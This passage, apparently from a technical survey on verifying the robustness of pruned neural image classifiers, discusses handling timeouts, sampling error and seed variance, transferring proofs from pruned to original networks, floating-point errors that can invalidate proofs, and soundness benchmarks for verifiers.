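| + ReLU pruning | 6.43 | 3.44 | 3.1 |
| + stability loss | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.4 |

Small-weight pruning cut the average verification time by 10.3 seconds, and 9.6 of those came from fewer timeouts. The average for finished runs fell only from 6.3 to 5.0 seconds, but this understates the improvement because runs that used to time out and now finish are usually slow, which raises the average.

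*Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) explains that dropping timeouts systematically underestimates the true running time, as does recording them at the time limit.

A third option is to penalise unfinished runs. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, in *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs*, define a penalised average that counts each one as a multiple of the time limit. A multiple of 1 gives the ordinary average. They mostly use 10, a version known as PAR10. As the multiple grows without bound, methods are ranked first by how many problems they solve and then by time.

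The choice matters for the best-known speed-up in this work, the 13-fold gain from the stability loss on MNIST at ε = 0.1:

| Treatment of timeouts | Control (s) | With stability loss (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 3.07 | 0.43 | 7 times |
| Enter them at 120 s | 6.43 | 0.49 | 13 times |
| Enter them at 1,200 s (PAR10) | 37.4 | 1.03 | 36 times |

The network with the stability loss is faster in every row, but the size of the speed-up depends partly on the penalty chosen for timeouts. The penalty is set by how much a timeout should count against a method, not by an estimate of how long the proof would have taken.

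The median is less sensitive to the time limit, which does not affect it as long as more than half of the runs finish. For the first MNIST network, the median is more than an hour. But a median does not measure how long the slower half of the images take, and Hutter and colleagues warn that a method with a good median may still fail to finish on almost half of its problems.

### Plotting the share solved against time

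A curve of the share of images solved against time avoids having to pick one treatment. It also shows what the ordinary average measures. In clinical trials, Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose averaging survival only up to a chosen date, which equals the area under the survival curve up to that date. If "survival" means that an image is still unsolved, an average with timeouts entered at the limit is the same quantity:

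average of min(T, limit) = area under the unsolved share, from 0 to the limit

Here T is the time a run would need without a limit. The average is a sound estimate of how long the verifier runs with the limit, but not of how long the proofs take.

The curves for two networks can cross, and changing the time limit may then reverse the comparison, as *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* points out for survival times. Suppose half the images for network A take 1 second and half take 1,000, while every image for network B takes 100. If timeouts count as the full limit, a limit of 60 seconds gives A an average of 30.5 seconds and B an average of 60. With a limit of 3,600 seconds, A averages 500.5 and B averages 100.

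Real verifiers' curves also cross. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran eight exact verifiers on 79 published networks, with 100 images per network and up to an hour per problem. On MNIST networks with ReLUs, MN-BaB had solved more problems than β-CROWN early on, but by the end β-CROWN had solved 2,247 of the 2,500 problems and MN-BaB 2,103. On CIFAR-10, MN-BaB again started well, but BaDNB overtook it.

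Hutter and colleagues found that very short time limits favour algorithms that start well, even if others would do better with more time. But changing the limit doesn't always change the ranking. They cite an earlier comparison of SAT solvers, programs that look for assignments satisfying a logical formula, in which the results were fairly robust across three limits.

Survival analysis can also compare two methods without giving timeouts an invented value. In *Statistical Methodology for Comparison of SAT Solvers*, Nikolić uses the probability that the first solver finishes sooner plus half the probability of a tie, and counts two timeouts as a tie. One could calculate this for two versions of a network over the same test images. But if every run has the same time limit, no statistical method can recover what would have happened beyond it without further assumptions.

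Nikolić also shows that a single run can mislead. He ran four SAT solvers on 50 reordered versions of each formula, with a limit of 1,200 seconds. Reordering the parts of a formula leaves the problem logically the same. Yet in three comparisons between solvers, choosing the versions at random would have swapped the solvers' ranks with a probability of 6% to 26%. A similar check is possible in verification, because reordering the neurons within a layer does not change a network's function.

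### Hardware, software and failures other than timeouts

A faster machine does more computation within the same time limit, so provable accuracies measured on different machines are not directly comparable. In the verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues use machines of equal cost. They also measure how long each tool takes to start on trivial networks and adjust its time limits accordingly.

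König and colleagues also adjusted for cost. Renting a computer with a graphics processor cost 46.9 times as much as renting an ordinary one, so they cut the time limit for verifiers that use graphics processors by that factor, from an hour to about 77 seconds. On the ReLU networks, this made little difference to the number of problems solved. BaDNB's total fell from 2,332 to 2,217 on CIFAR-10, and β-CROWN's from 2,247 to 2,245 on MNIST, because these verifiers had solved most of those problems within the shorter limit. The average running time would have changed far more if it counted each unsolved problem as taking the full time limit.

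Timeouts also depend on the software version. König and colleagues ran the verifier VeriNet through a common interface that used an older version than the standalone program, and they acknowledge that this could have affected its results. Xiao and colleagues used Gurobi 7.5.2. Newer versions have special methods for neural networks, so the same networks might have fewer timeouts today.

A time limit may also exclude the time spent building the verification problem. For Xiao and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, building took 402 seconds per image and solving took 20, so the 120-second limit evidently applied only to solving.

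Verifiers can also leave problems undecided because they run out of memory or can't read the input. In König and colleagues' experiment, the verifier nnenum left 746 MNIST problems unsolved because it reached its memory limit of 3 gigabytes. With 30 gigabytes, it had no memory failures but timed out on 667 problems, so it solved only 79 more. Another verifier, Neurify, left 1,629 unsolved, about 1,000 of them because it did not support the image format.

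Counting each failure as 3,600 seconds can make a fast verifier look slow. Neurify averaged 1,964 seconds on the 1,913 MNIST problems that at least one verifier running on CPUs could solve. It failed on 1,042 of them, and those failures account for about 1,961 seconds of the average. It solved the rest in about 7 seconds on average.

### What a paper should report

A paper should report the shares of problems proved, refuted (the verifier found a counterexample) and undecided separately. A count of "solved" problems combines the first two. König and colleagues report that the verifier MN-BaB solved more than 1,600 CIFAR-10 problems in their experiment, but they list only 16 proofs for it. Another verifier, nnenum, solved 76, including 26 proofs.

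The shares should be calculated over all the test images, including undecided ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which verifies parts of networks that are meant to explain the networks' behaviour, leaves timeouts out of its robustness statistics. It does report the timeout rate (1% to 5% in its main experiments), the 45-second limit and the hardware. With so few timeouts, leaving them out can change a result by at most five percentage points. For the first MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues, leaving them out would raise the proven share from 19% (19 of 100 images) to 83% (19 of 23).

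Readers also need to know the time limit and whether it includes building the problem, as well as the processor, memory, and versions of the verifier and solver. Memory failures and other errors should have their own counts. Plotting separate curves for the number of proofs and counterexamples found over time lets readers calculate the results for any shorter limit. Publishing the outcome and time for every image is better still, because others can then combine the verifier's counterexamples with those from an attack.

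A paper that reports an average verification time should state which images it covers. Li and colleagues report an average of 278.9 seconds per image for their unpruned CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 300 seconds. That network misclassifies 17.6% of test images. If the average included those images at almost no time each, it could hardly have exceeded 247 seconds, so it probably leaves them out.

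## How far can results on a hundred test images be trusted?

Two hundred test images were enough to show that pruning raised provable accuracy from 1.5% to 26%, but too few to show that one pruning method was 2.5 percentage points better than another. Besides sampling error, results depend on how researchers choose the images and the pruning level, and on the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. In one experiment, changing only the seed changed the number of successful proofs by as much as 83 out of 100.

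### Why studies verify so few images

Measuring ordinary accuracy on 10,000 images takes seconds or minutes, but verification needs a separate proof for each image. Verifying the adversarially trained MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues took about an hour per image, including the time to build the verification problem. At that rate, 100 images take four days and the full test set would take almost 14 months. Li and colleagues set a limit of 300 seconds for each of 200 images. With that limit, verifying a network after each of 16 rounds of pruning would take up to 11 days for one method on one dataset.

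*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that test sets often contain similar images, yet most verifiers check them one by one. It proposes verifying images in groups to reduce the total time. Most studies instead verify a subset and treat the result as an estimate for the rest.

### Sampling error

Suppose a verifier proves a share p of n randomly chosen images. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the share it would prove on all images of the same kind:

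( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, intervals calculated this way contain the correct share for about 95% of random samples. For 19 proofs in 100 images, the formula gives (0.209 ± 0.079)/1.038, or about 12% to 28%. The same calculation for other results in this field gives:

| Images proved robust | Provable accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 0.5–4.3% |
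| 19 of 100 | 19% | 12.5–27.8% |
| 52 of 200 | 26% | 20.4–32.5% |
| 9,158 of 10,000 | 91.58% | 91.0–92.1% |

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), works poorly near 0% and 100%. For 3 proofs in 200 images, its lower limit is below zero. With either formula, halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many images.

The confidence interval covers only the share of images that the verifier proves robust within the chosen time limit. True adversarial accuracy remains uncertain even on the sampled images, because the verifier leaves some of them undecided.

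### Comparing two networks on the same images

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues proved 47 of 200 images (23.5%) robust after pruning weights by magnitude and 52 (26.0%) after removing channels by network slimming. If the two results came from separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −6 to +11 percentage points.

But both networks were tested on the same images, and an image that is easy for one network is often easy for another. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured this on 12 MNIST networks in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For each correctly classified image, they estimated the critical ε, the largest radius at which the network provably keeps the correct answer, and then compared how pairs of networks ranked the same test images. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order, averaged 0.39 and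 ranged from 0.13 to 0.72 across pairs. Networks with similar architectures tended to agree more.

McNemar's test uses this overlap by counting only the images on which the outcomes differ. The numbers below are invented, apart from the totals of 47 and 52:

| | Proved for network B | Not proved for network B |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for network A | 40 | 7 |
| Not proved for network A | 12 | 141 |

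The 40 images proved for both networks and the 141 proved for neither do not help decide which network is better. If the networks were equally good, each of the other 19 images would be as likely to favour A as B. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur 36% of the time, so this result is no evidence of a difference. The standard error of the difference is √(19 − 5²/200)/200, or 2.2 points. Treating the two networks' results as separate samples would give 4.3 points.

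The published totals do not include the number of images proved for both CIFAR-10 networks, but no overlap would make the difference between the networks statistically significant. The strongest possible evidence would be five images proved only after network slimming and none proved only after magnitude pruning. If the methods are equally good, a split this uneven in either direction has a probability of 2 × (½)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

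The rise from 3 proofs to 52 after slimming is very unlikely to be chance, however many images the verifier proved for both networks. Even if it proved none for both, a split at least as uneven as 52 to 3 would occur by chance with a probability of about 1.5 in a trillion.

For some results, the conclusion depends on how many images were proved for both networks being compared. On SVHN, Li and colleagues proved 83 of 200 images after pruning with HYDRA and 62 after magnitude pruning. The probability of such a split arising by chance is about one in a million if the 83 include all of the 62, but about 10% if they include none. Publishing the outcome for every image would show the overlap without further verification.

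### How researchers choose the images

The Wilson interval assumes a random sample, but many studies do not choose their images at random. Guidotti and colleagues, for example, kept only 20 images on which an attack had the same outcome for every version of a network. This gives the verifiers similar tasks, which helps when comparing their speed. But it removes the images on which pruning changed the attack's outcome, so the sample cannot be used to measure how pruning affects robustness.

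The 19 problems for Marabou are even less like a random sample. For images with a known adversarial example, Guidotti and colleagues asked Marabou to find an adversarial example with the same wrong class. They used only one image on which the attack had failed, and tested each of its nine wrong classes separately. Nine of the 19 problems therefore concern a single image, so their results are probably closely related.

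The filtered sample still allows a paired test of the verifiers' success. At the heaviest pruning setting, ERAN solved all 20 problems on the smaller MNIST network after neuron pruning and 14 after weight pruning. All six differences favour neuron pruning. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of all six favouring the same one would be 2 × (½)⁶, or 3.1%. This is moderate evidence that ERAN solves more problems after neuron pruning, but only for images that pass the filter.

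Other studies take the first images in the test set. This is convenient and prevents researchers from picking favourable images, but the order of a dataset may not be random. MNIST's creators describe its first 5,000 test images as cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. A result on the first 100 may therefore be too optimistic for the full set, although a comparison between two networks on those images is less affected.

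A small sample can also contain an unusual mix of classes. The first 100 MNIST test images include 15 sevens but only two eights. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that robustness on MNIST differed significantly between classes in most cases, so the mix can change the result. Stratified sampling, which fixes the number of images from each class, avoids this. Bosman, Berger and colleagues used it for a set of traffic signs with many classes. They also did not replace images that were too hard to verify, because adding easier ones would have biased the sample.

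### Which images count in the percentage

Some papers divide the number of proofs by all test images, and others only by those the network classifies correctly. The second choice can reward a network for misclassifying difficult images. For the two pruned CIFAR-10 networks of Li and colleagues, the figures are:

| Pruning method | Test accuracy | Proved, of all images | Proved, of correctly classified images |
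|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 62.2% | 23.5% | about 38% |
| Network slimming | 56.9% | 26.0% | about 46% |

The gap grows from 2.5 to about 8 points although the number of proofs is the same. Much of the increase comes from the second network's lower test accuracy. Dividing by correctly classified images also means each network is evaluated on its own set of images, as in the study by Bosman and colleagues.

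Even within one table, the images may differ from row to row. Xiao and colleagues verified most of their networks on all 10,000 test images, but used only 100 for the first MNIST network, with a longer time limit, and the first 1,000 for the larger networks. At ε = 0.2, provable accuracy was 89.10% for the larger network trained with the stability loss and 89.79% for the smaller one. The sampling error on 1,000 images is about two points either way, so these figures do not show which network is better. Counting the smaller network's proofs on the same 1,000 images would have allowed a paired comparison.

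### Choosing the pruning level on the reported images

Li and colleagues chose the best pruning level using the same images as for the reported results. The highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. If 16 pruning levels were equally good and each estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best would appear about 1.8 points better than it really was. Every level was tested on the same images, so the actual errors are not independent and the bias is probably smaller.

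Selecting the best pruning level matters little for the large gains after adversarial training. For weight pruning, provable accuracy was highest at the last level tested, so the trend was clear and left little room for a lucky choice. Selection matters more for certified training, where many levels gave similar results. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best level of magnitude pruning was only half a point above the unpruned network, and selection alone could produce a gain of that size.

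A comparison in the same paper gives some idea of the effect. For the main certified training results, Li and colleagues averaged five runs at each level, then chose the best level. When they instead chose the best level for each run before averaging, provable accuracy was 0.2 to 2.3 points higher. They found that similar levels worked well with different seeds, so researchers could choose the level on one set of images and networks and report results on another.

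### How robustness varies with the radius

The choice of radius can decide which network looks better. Bosman and colleagues found each image's critical ε by binary search over 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, allowing up to an hour of processor time per attempt. The most efficient version of the search took about 12 attempts per image. An image counts as proved at any radius up to its critical ε, so the distribution of these values gives provable accuracy at every radius.

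At ε = 0.012, one network's prediction stayed the same on 100% of correctly classified training images and another's on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%, so which of the two networks appears more robust depends on the radius tested.

Bosman and colleagues also suggest that using these distributions could reduce the number of images needed. For 11 of their 12 ordinarily trained networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, a standard curve with a long tail towards large values. If the curve fits, a moderate sample is enough to estimate the share at any radius. But the curve did not fit most of the adversarially trained networks.

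With so few images, failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that none exists. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test images. But with about 100 images in each group, the distributions must differ by about 19 percentage points at some radius for the test to reach significance, so it could easily miss a difference of 10 points.

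### Variation between training runs

Testing more images gives a better estimate for one trained network. It does not show whether another network trained in the same way would do as well. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds and verified each on the same 100 images. Test accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but the number of proofs varied enormously:

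| ε | Average number proved | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

The average number of proofs falls by almost 60 between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, so many images must have a critical ε in this narrow range. This may explain why the count varies so much between seeds, since a seed that shifted every critical ε by only 0.001 would change the count by about 30. On the Mars images, where the count falls more gradually, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii and 11.8 at the largest radius.

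With so much variation, only a large effect of pruning would stand out. As an invented example, suppose researchers compare ten of these networks at ε = 0.006 with ten pruned ones, and the number of proofs has a standard deviation of 22.3 in both groups. If the two groups were independent, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be

√(22.3²/10 + 22.3²/10) = 10.0

A 3-point gain from pruning would have a 95% interval of roughly −18 to +24 points, too wide to show whether pruning helped or hurt. A 30-point loss would be clear because its interval, roughly −51 to −9 points, is entirely below zero.

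If the researchers made each pruned network from an unpruned one with the same seed, the groups would not be independent, and it would be better to analyze the difference within each of the ten pairs. The precision of that analysis depends on the correlation between paired results. The 3-point gain would be statistically significant only if the correlation were above about 0.98, while the 30-point loss would be significant unless the correlation were below about −0.8.

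Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness and found that none reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2 and 10 points, less than the largest standard deviation in Le and Cao's own experiments, and they conclude that such improvements are likely unconvincing. This conclusion is too strong, because their networks had no adversarial or certified training, and the standard deviation was largest at radii where the number of proofs changed fastest. Networks trained for robustness at a fixed radius may vary much less, but only repeated runs of those methods can show whether they do.

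In the adversarial training results of Li and colleagues, all 27 pruned networks, made with nine methods on three datasets, had higher provable accuracy than the unpruned network for the same dataset, by 12.5 to 40 points. Lucky seeds are unlikely to explain such a consistent result, even though each dataset had only one unpruned network for comparison. The ranking of the nine methods is much less certain, because each result comes from one run on 200 images.

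Someone who needs a single verified network may train several and keep the best, since the proofs apply to that network. Le and Cao tested whether its advantage would carry over to other images by correlating the networks' results on the first 50 images with their results on the last 50. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the Mars result is inconclusive. Whether or not the advantage carries over, the best of ten seeds does not show that the training method is better.

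### A design that would settle a comparison

Suppose researchers want to detect a five-point difference in provable accuracy between two particular networks, with an 80% chance of success if the difference is real. For a paired test at the 5% level, the number of images is approximately

n = 7.85·d/δ²

where d is the share of images with different outcomes for the two networks and δ is the difference to detect, here 0.05. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% level and the 80% chance.

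| Comparison | Images needed |
|---|---|
| Same images, outcomes differ on 10% | about 310 |
| Same images, outcomes differ on 20% | about 630 |
| Separate samples, provable accuracy near 50% | about 1,570 per network |

A comparison between training methods also needs several seeds. One sound design is to train 15 pairs of networks, one network in each pair with pruning and one without, using the same seed for both. Each pair gets its own random sample of 200 test images, stratified by class. The variation among the 15 within-pair differences in results then includes both the effect of the seeds and the sampling error from the images.

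If the true differences vary between seeds with a standard deviation of five points, and outcomes differ on 20% of images, the variance for one pair is 5² + 10,000 × 0.2/200 = 35. The standard error over 15 pairs is then √(35/15), or about 1.5 points, small enough to detect a five-point difference more than 80% of the time. A few trial pairs would test these assumptions. At a radius like those in Le and Cao's MNIST experiment, the researchers might need many more than 15 pairs.

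Researchers should choose the pruning level and the strength of any penalty beforehand, using separate networks and images held out from the training data. Every network then gets the same time limit, which includes the time to build the problem, on the same type of machine. Misclassified and undecided images stay in the total and count as unproved. With a limit of 300 seconds, the 6,000 runs would take at most 21 days on one machine, or less than three days on eight.

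## Does the proof hold for the network that will be used?

A proof about a pruned network holds for the original only if the pruned network's margin is large enough to outweigh any difference between the two networks' outputs. Deploying the pruned network avoids this problem, but rounding errors can still invalidate the proof. In one experiment, researchers searched for mistakes inside boxes of inputs that an exact verifier had certified as safe, and found them in 82 of 320 attempts.

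### From the pruned network to the original

Let f be the original network and g the pruned one. Suppose that no logit differs between them by more than τ anywhere in the box of allowed inputs. For the correct class y and a rival class k, this means

f_y(x′) ≥ g_y(x′) − τ and f_k(x′) ≤ g_k(x′) + τ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) ≥ g_y(x′) − g_k(x′) − 2τ

If the pruned network's margin is above 2τ throughout the box, the original is therefore robust there too.

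With τ = 0.3, the pruned network's margin has to exceed 0.6 for the proof to carry over to the original. Suppose the pruned network's logits at its worst input are 2.0 for the correct class and 1.3 for the rival. The original's logit is then at least 1.7 for the correct class and at most 1.6 for the rival, so it still gives the correct answer. If the rival's logit is 1.5 instead, the pruned network is still right, but the original could have 1.7 for the correct class and 1.8 for the rival, and be wrong. An input that gives the pruned network a margin below −0.6 is a counterexample for the original too.

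Verification becomes harder because the verifier can no longer stop when its lower bound passes zero. The condition can also be stricter than necessary. If pruning lowers every logit by 0.3, τ is 0.3 but no margin changes. Bounding the change in each margin directly would avoid this.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this transfer rule. Ising solvers are machines, some of them optical, that search over many two-valued variables at once. They can handle only a limited number of variables, so verifying a smaller network is attractive.

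The paper gets τ from a formula that adds up the possible error from each layer l:

τ = Σ D_l · H_(l−1) · (product of S_j over all later layers j)

D_l is the largest sum of absolute weight changes at any neuron in layer l. H_(l−1) is an upper bound on the size of the values entering layer l, and S_j is the largest sum of absolute weights at any neuron in layer j of the pruned network.

This bound can be too large to be useful. Suppose pruning changes only the first layer, where the removed weights sum to at most 0.05 per neuron and no input exceeds 1. If S is 5 in each of the next two layers, τ is 0.05 × 5 × 5 = 1.25, and the pruned network needs a margin above 2.5. Removing only tiny weights doesn't guarantee a small D. Each neuron in the fully connected hidden layer of Xiao and colleagues' small MNIST network has 1,568 incoming weights. Removing 1,000 of them, each just below the paper's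 pruning threshold of 0.001, would make D almost 1.

Fine-tuning makes the bound worse, because D then includes the changes to all the surviving weights. The formula also assumes that the neurons' constants stay the same. Li, Liu and colleagues do not test the transfer rule experimentally, so it is unclear how often the margins would be large enough.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

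Comparing the two networks' outputs on many inputs gives only a lower bound on τ, but the transfer rule needs an upper bound over the whole box. One way to get it is to put the networks side by side, subtract their logits in an extra layer, and verify the combined network. That network contains every ReLU of the original, though, and pruning was meant to reduce the number of ReLUs to verify. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that, in the worst case, proving that two networks' outputs stay within a given distance is as hard as ordinary verification.

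Differential verification uses the similarity between the networks to make this easier. Suppose a neuron computes 2·z₀ in the original network and 1.9·z₀ in the pruned one, with z₀ in [0, 1]. Bounding the two neurons separately gives ranges of [0, 2] and [0, 1.9], which allow a difference from −1.9 to 2. But both neurons receive the same z₀, so the difference is 0.1·z₀, which is at most 0.1.

*ReluDiff* (2020) bounds the differences between corresponding neurons and passes these bounds from layer to layer. If h and h′ are the values entering a layer in the two networks, and W and W′ are its weights, the difference after the weighted sums is

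W·h − W′·h′ = (W − W′)·h + W′·(h − h′)

plus any difference in the constants. The first term comes from the changed weights and the second from differences in earlier layers. A ReLU cannot increase the distance between two numbers, so small differences stay small unless the weights amplify them. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightens the method with better approximations of how a ReLU changes the difference.

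Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, tracks bounds on each network and on the difference between them. It writes the bounds as linear functions of shared variables, which preserves some of the relationships between neurons. The two networks need the same number of layers, but the tool can pad a narrower layer with zeros, so it also works after neuron pruning. For proving that the networks' outputs stay within a given distance of each other, its median speed-up was more than 10-fold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools and 4.5-fold in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN. The advantage depends on the two networks having similar weights, so it will probably shrink after heavy pruning and retraining.

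Differential verification does not help prove that two networks always choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues argue that the approach itself has this limitation, whatever kind of bounds the tool uses. Where two classes are nearly tied, a tiny difference between the networks can change the answer, so a bound on the difference is not enough. The transfer rule avoids this problem because the pruned network's proof already rules out near-ties.

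Intermediate results from the pruned network's proof do not carry over automatically either. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) makes verification up to 1.9 times faster by saving combinations of active and inactive neurons that a verifier has ruled out and reusing them in later proofs. Its guarantee holds only if both proofs are about the same network.

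### Pruning that provably changes nothing

If pruning leaves the network's function unchanged, τ is zero and any positive margin carries over. Deleting always-inactive neurons and merging always-active ones into the next layer achieves this. For example, with z₀ in [0, 1], the neurons ReLU(z₀ + 2) and ReLU(2 − z₀) are always active. If the next layer computes 3h₁ + h₂ − 5 from them, the result is

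3(z₀ + 2) + (2 − z₀) − 5 = 2·z₀ + 3

A single weight and a constant replace both neurons.

Such a replacement is valid only for the inputs on which the neurons are stable. Serra and colleagues required stability over every possible image, so their compressed network can replace the original for any image. The reduction by Zhong and colleagues holds only in the box around one image, so it can speed up the proof for that image but cannot produce a smaller network for general use.

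The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes an option in between, which divides the input domain into slices and represents the original network by a family of networks, one for each slice. The method looks for redundant neurons as well as those with zero weights, and uses verification to show that the pruned network is equivalent to the original. Smaller slices should allow more pruning, because more neurons are stable within them. But users have to store several networks and choose the right one for each input.

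### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

These equivalences hold for exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore produce slightly different logits if they do the arithmetic in a different order.

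Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can make a proof wrong in practice. They used the small network design of Xiao and colleagues, trained with PGD and the ReLU stability loss, and the exact verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier can only just prove it robust. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth of its original brightness would make the proof fail.
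2. Use the verifier to find the input in the box where the margin is almost zero.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, keeping those that lower the margin, until the running network gives a wrong answer.

They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions. The attack succeeded in 16 of the 160 MNIST cases and 66 of the 160 CIFAR-10 cases. The most vulnerable method was Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm for graphics processors that has larger rounding errors. With it, the attack succeeded on 7 of the 32 MNIST images and 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images.

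Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the attack's success rate of about 26% does not mean that a quarter of ordinary proofs are false. Most proofs probably have a larger margin. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds left a safety margin that the exact verifier's bounds did not.

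Rounding errors can invalidate CROWN's proofs if an attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN reported a proof, although the network made mistakes when it ran. They exploited the step in which a verifier merges always-active ReLUs into the next layer. The merged weights are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they round differently from the original layers. Lossless pruning has the same weakness, so a proof about the compressed network does not strictly cover the original as it runs.

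Verifying with a slightly larger ε or requiring a slightly larger margin gives some protection, but guarantees nothing without a proven bound on the rounding error. If rounding changes each logit of the running network by at most η, the transfer rule requires the pruned network's margin to exceed 2τ + 2η. The verifier must also account for rounding in its own calculations. The bound η applies only to particular software and hardware, so switching to a faster convolution algorithm or less precise numbers may invalidate it.

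Another option is to round the weights and activations coarsely, so that the verifier and the running network can compute exactly the same values. Binarised networks are an extreme case, and exact verifiers exist for them.

### Checking the verifier

The 2026 verification competition tightened its rules on rounding. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that the tolerance changes the problem, because a network with no counterexample inside the original box may have one just outside it. One tool could then prove the network robust while another returned a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct.

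The organisers now require every counterexample to lie inside the original box, with no tolerance. They run the network on each counterexample with a fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof. The result in borderline cases may still depend on the software.

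False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. In the 2023 competition, the Marabou team reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of image classifiers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark of networks with known counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss.

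Training for the benchmark has two goals. The network must misclassify a chosen point in the box, but only by a small margin, because a large margin would make the point easier for an attack to find. The network must also resist attacks elsewhere in the box, so its training includes adversarial training. The benchmark then excludes any problem for which a stronger attack finds a counterexample. It has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

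The competition uses its own version of this benchmark. In 2025 every problem had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues treated any reported proof as a likely bug. The 2026 version has 60 problems, and some of its networks are robust:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
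| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| N2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The competition also counts missing counterexamples as incorrect results, so the penalties are not necessarily for false proofs. NeuralSAT solved all 100 problems in another benchmark with known answers, which encodes logical formulas as networks. A verifier can therefore pass one soundness test and still be penalised on another.

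A quick check for a study of pruning is to attack every image that the verifier has proved robust. A single successful attack reveals a false proof or a rounding problem. Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence, since SoundnessBench shows that attacks can miss them. In the longer term, the organisers want to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### What a sound proof leaves out

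Every new image needs its own proof, which may be practical when a proof takes only a few seconds. But the correct label of a new image is usually unknown, so the proof would show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

The proof also doesn't cover perturbations larger than ε. In Le and Cao's unpruned MNIST networks, raising ε by a third made most of the proofs fail.

Many ordinary changes that people barely notice fall outside the box. At ε = 0.1, a proof covers brightening every pixel by 0.05 but not by 0.15. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can change the pixels at its edges from black to white, a difference of almost 1.

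Verifiers can handle some of these changes if someone describes them mathematically. One competition benchmark places a second network in front of an MNIST classifier to generate slanted versions of a digit. The verifier checks a range of that network's settings. Six tools solved all 72 problems, but their proofs cover only the images the second network can generate. Another benchmark covers camera movements in indoor scenes, with ranges as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.
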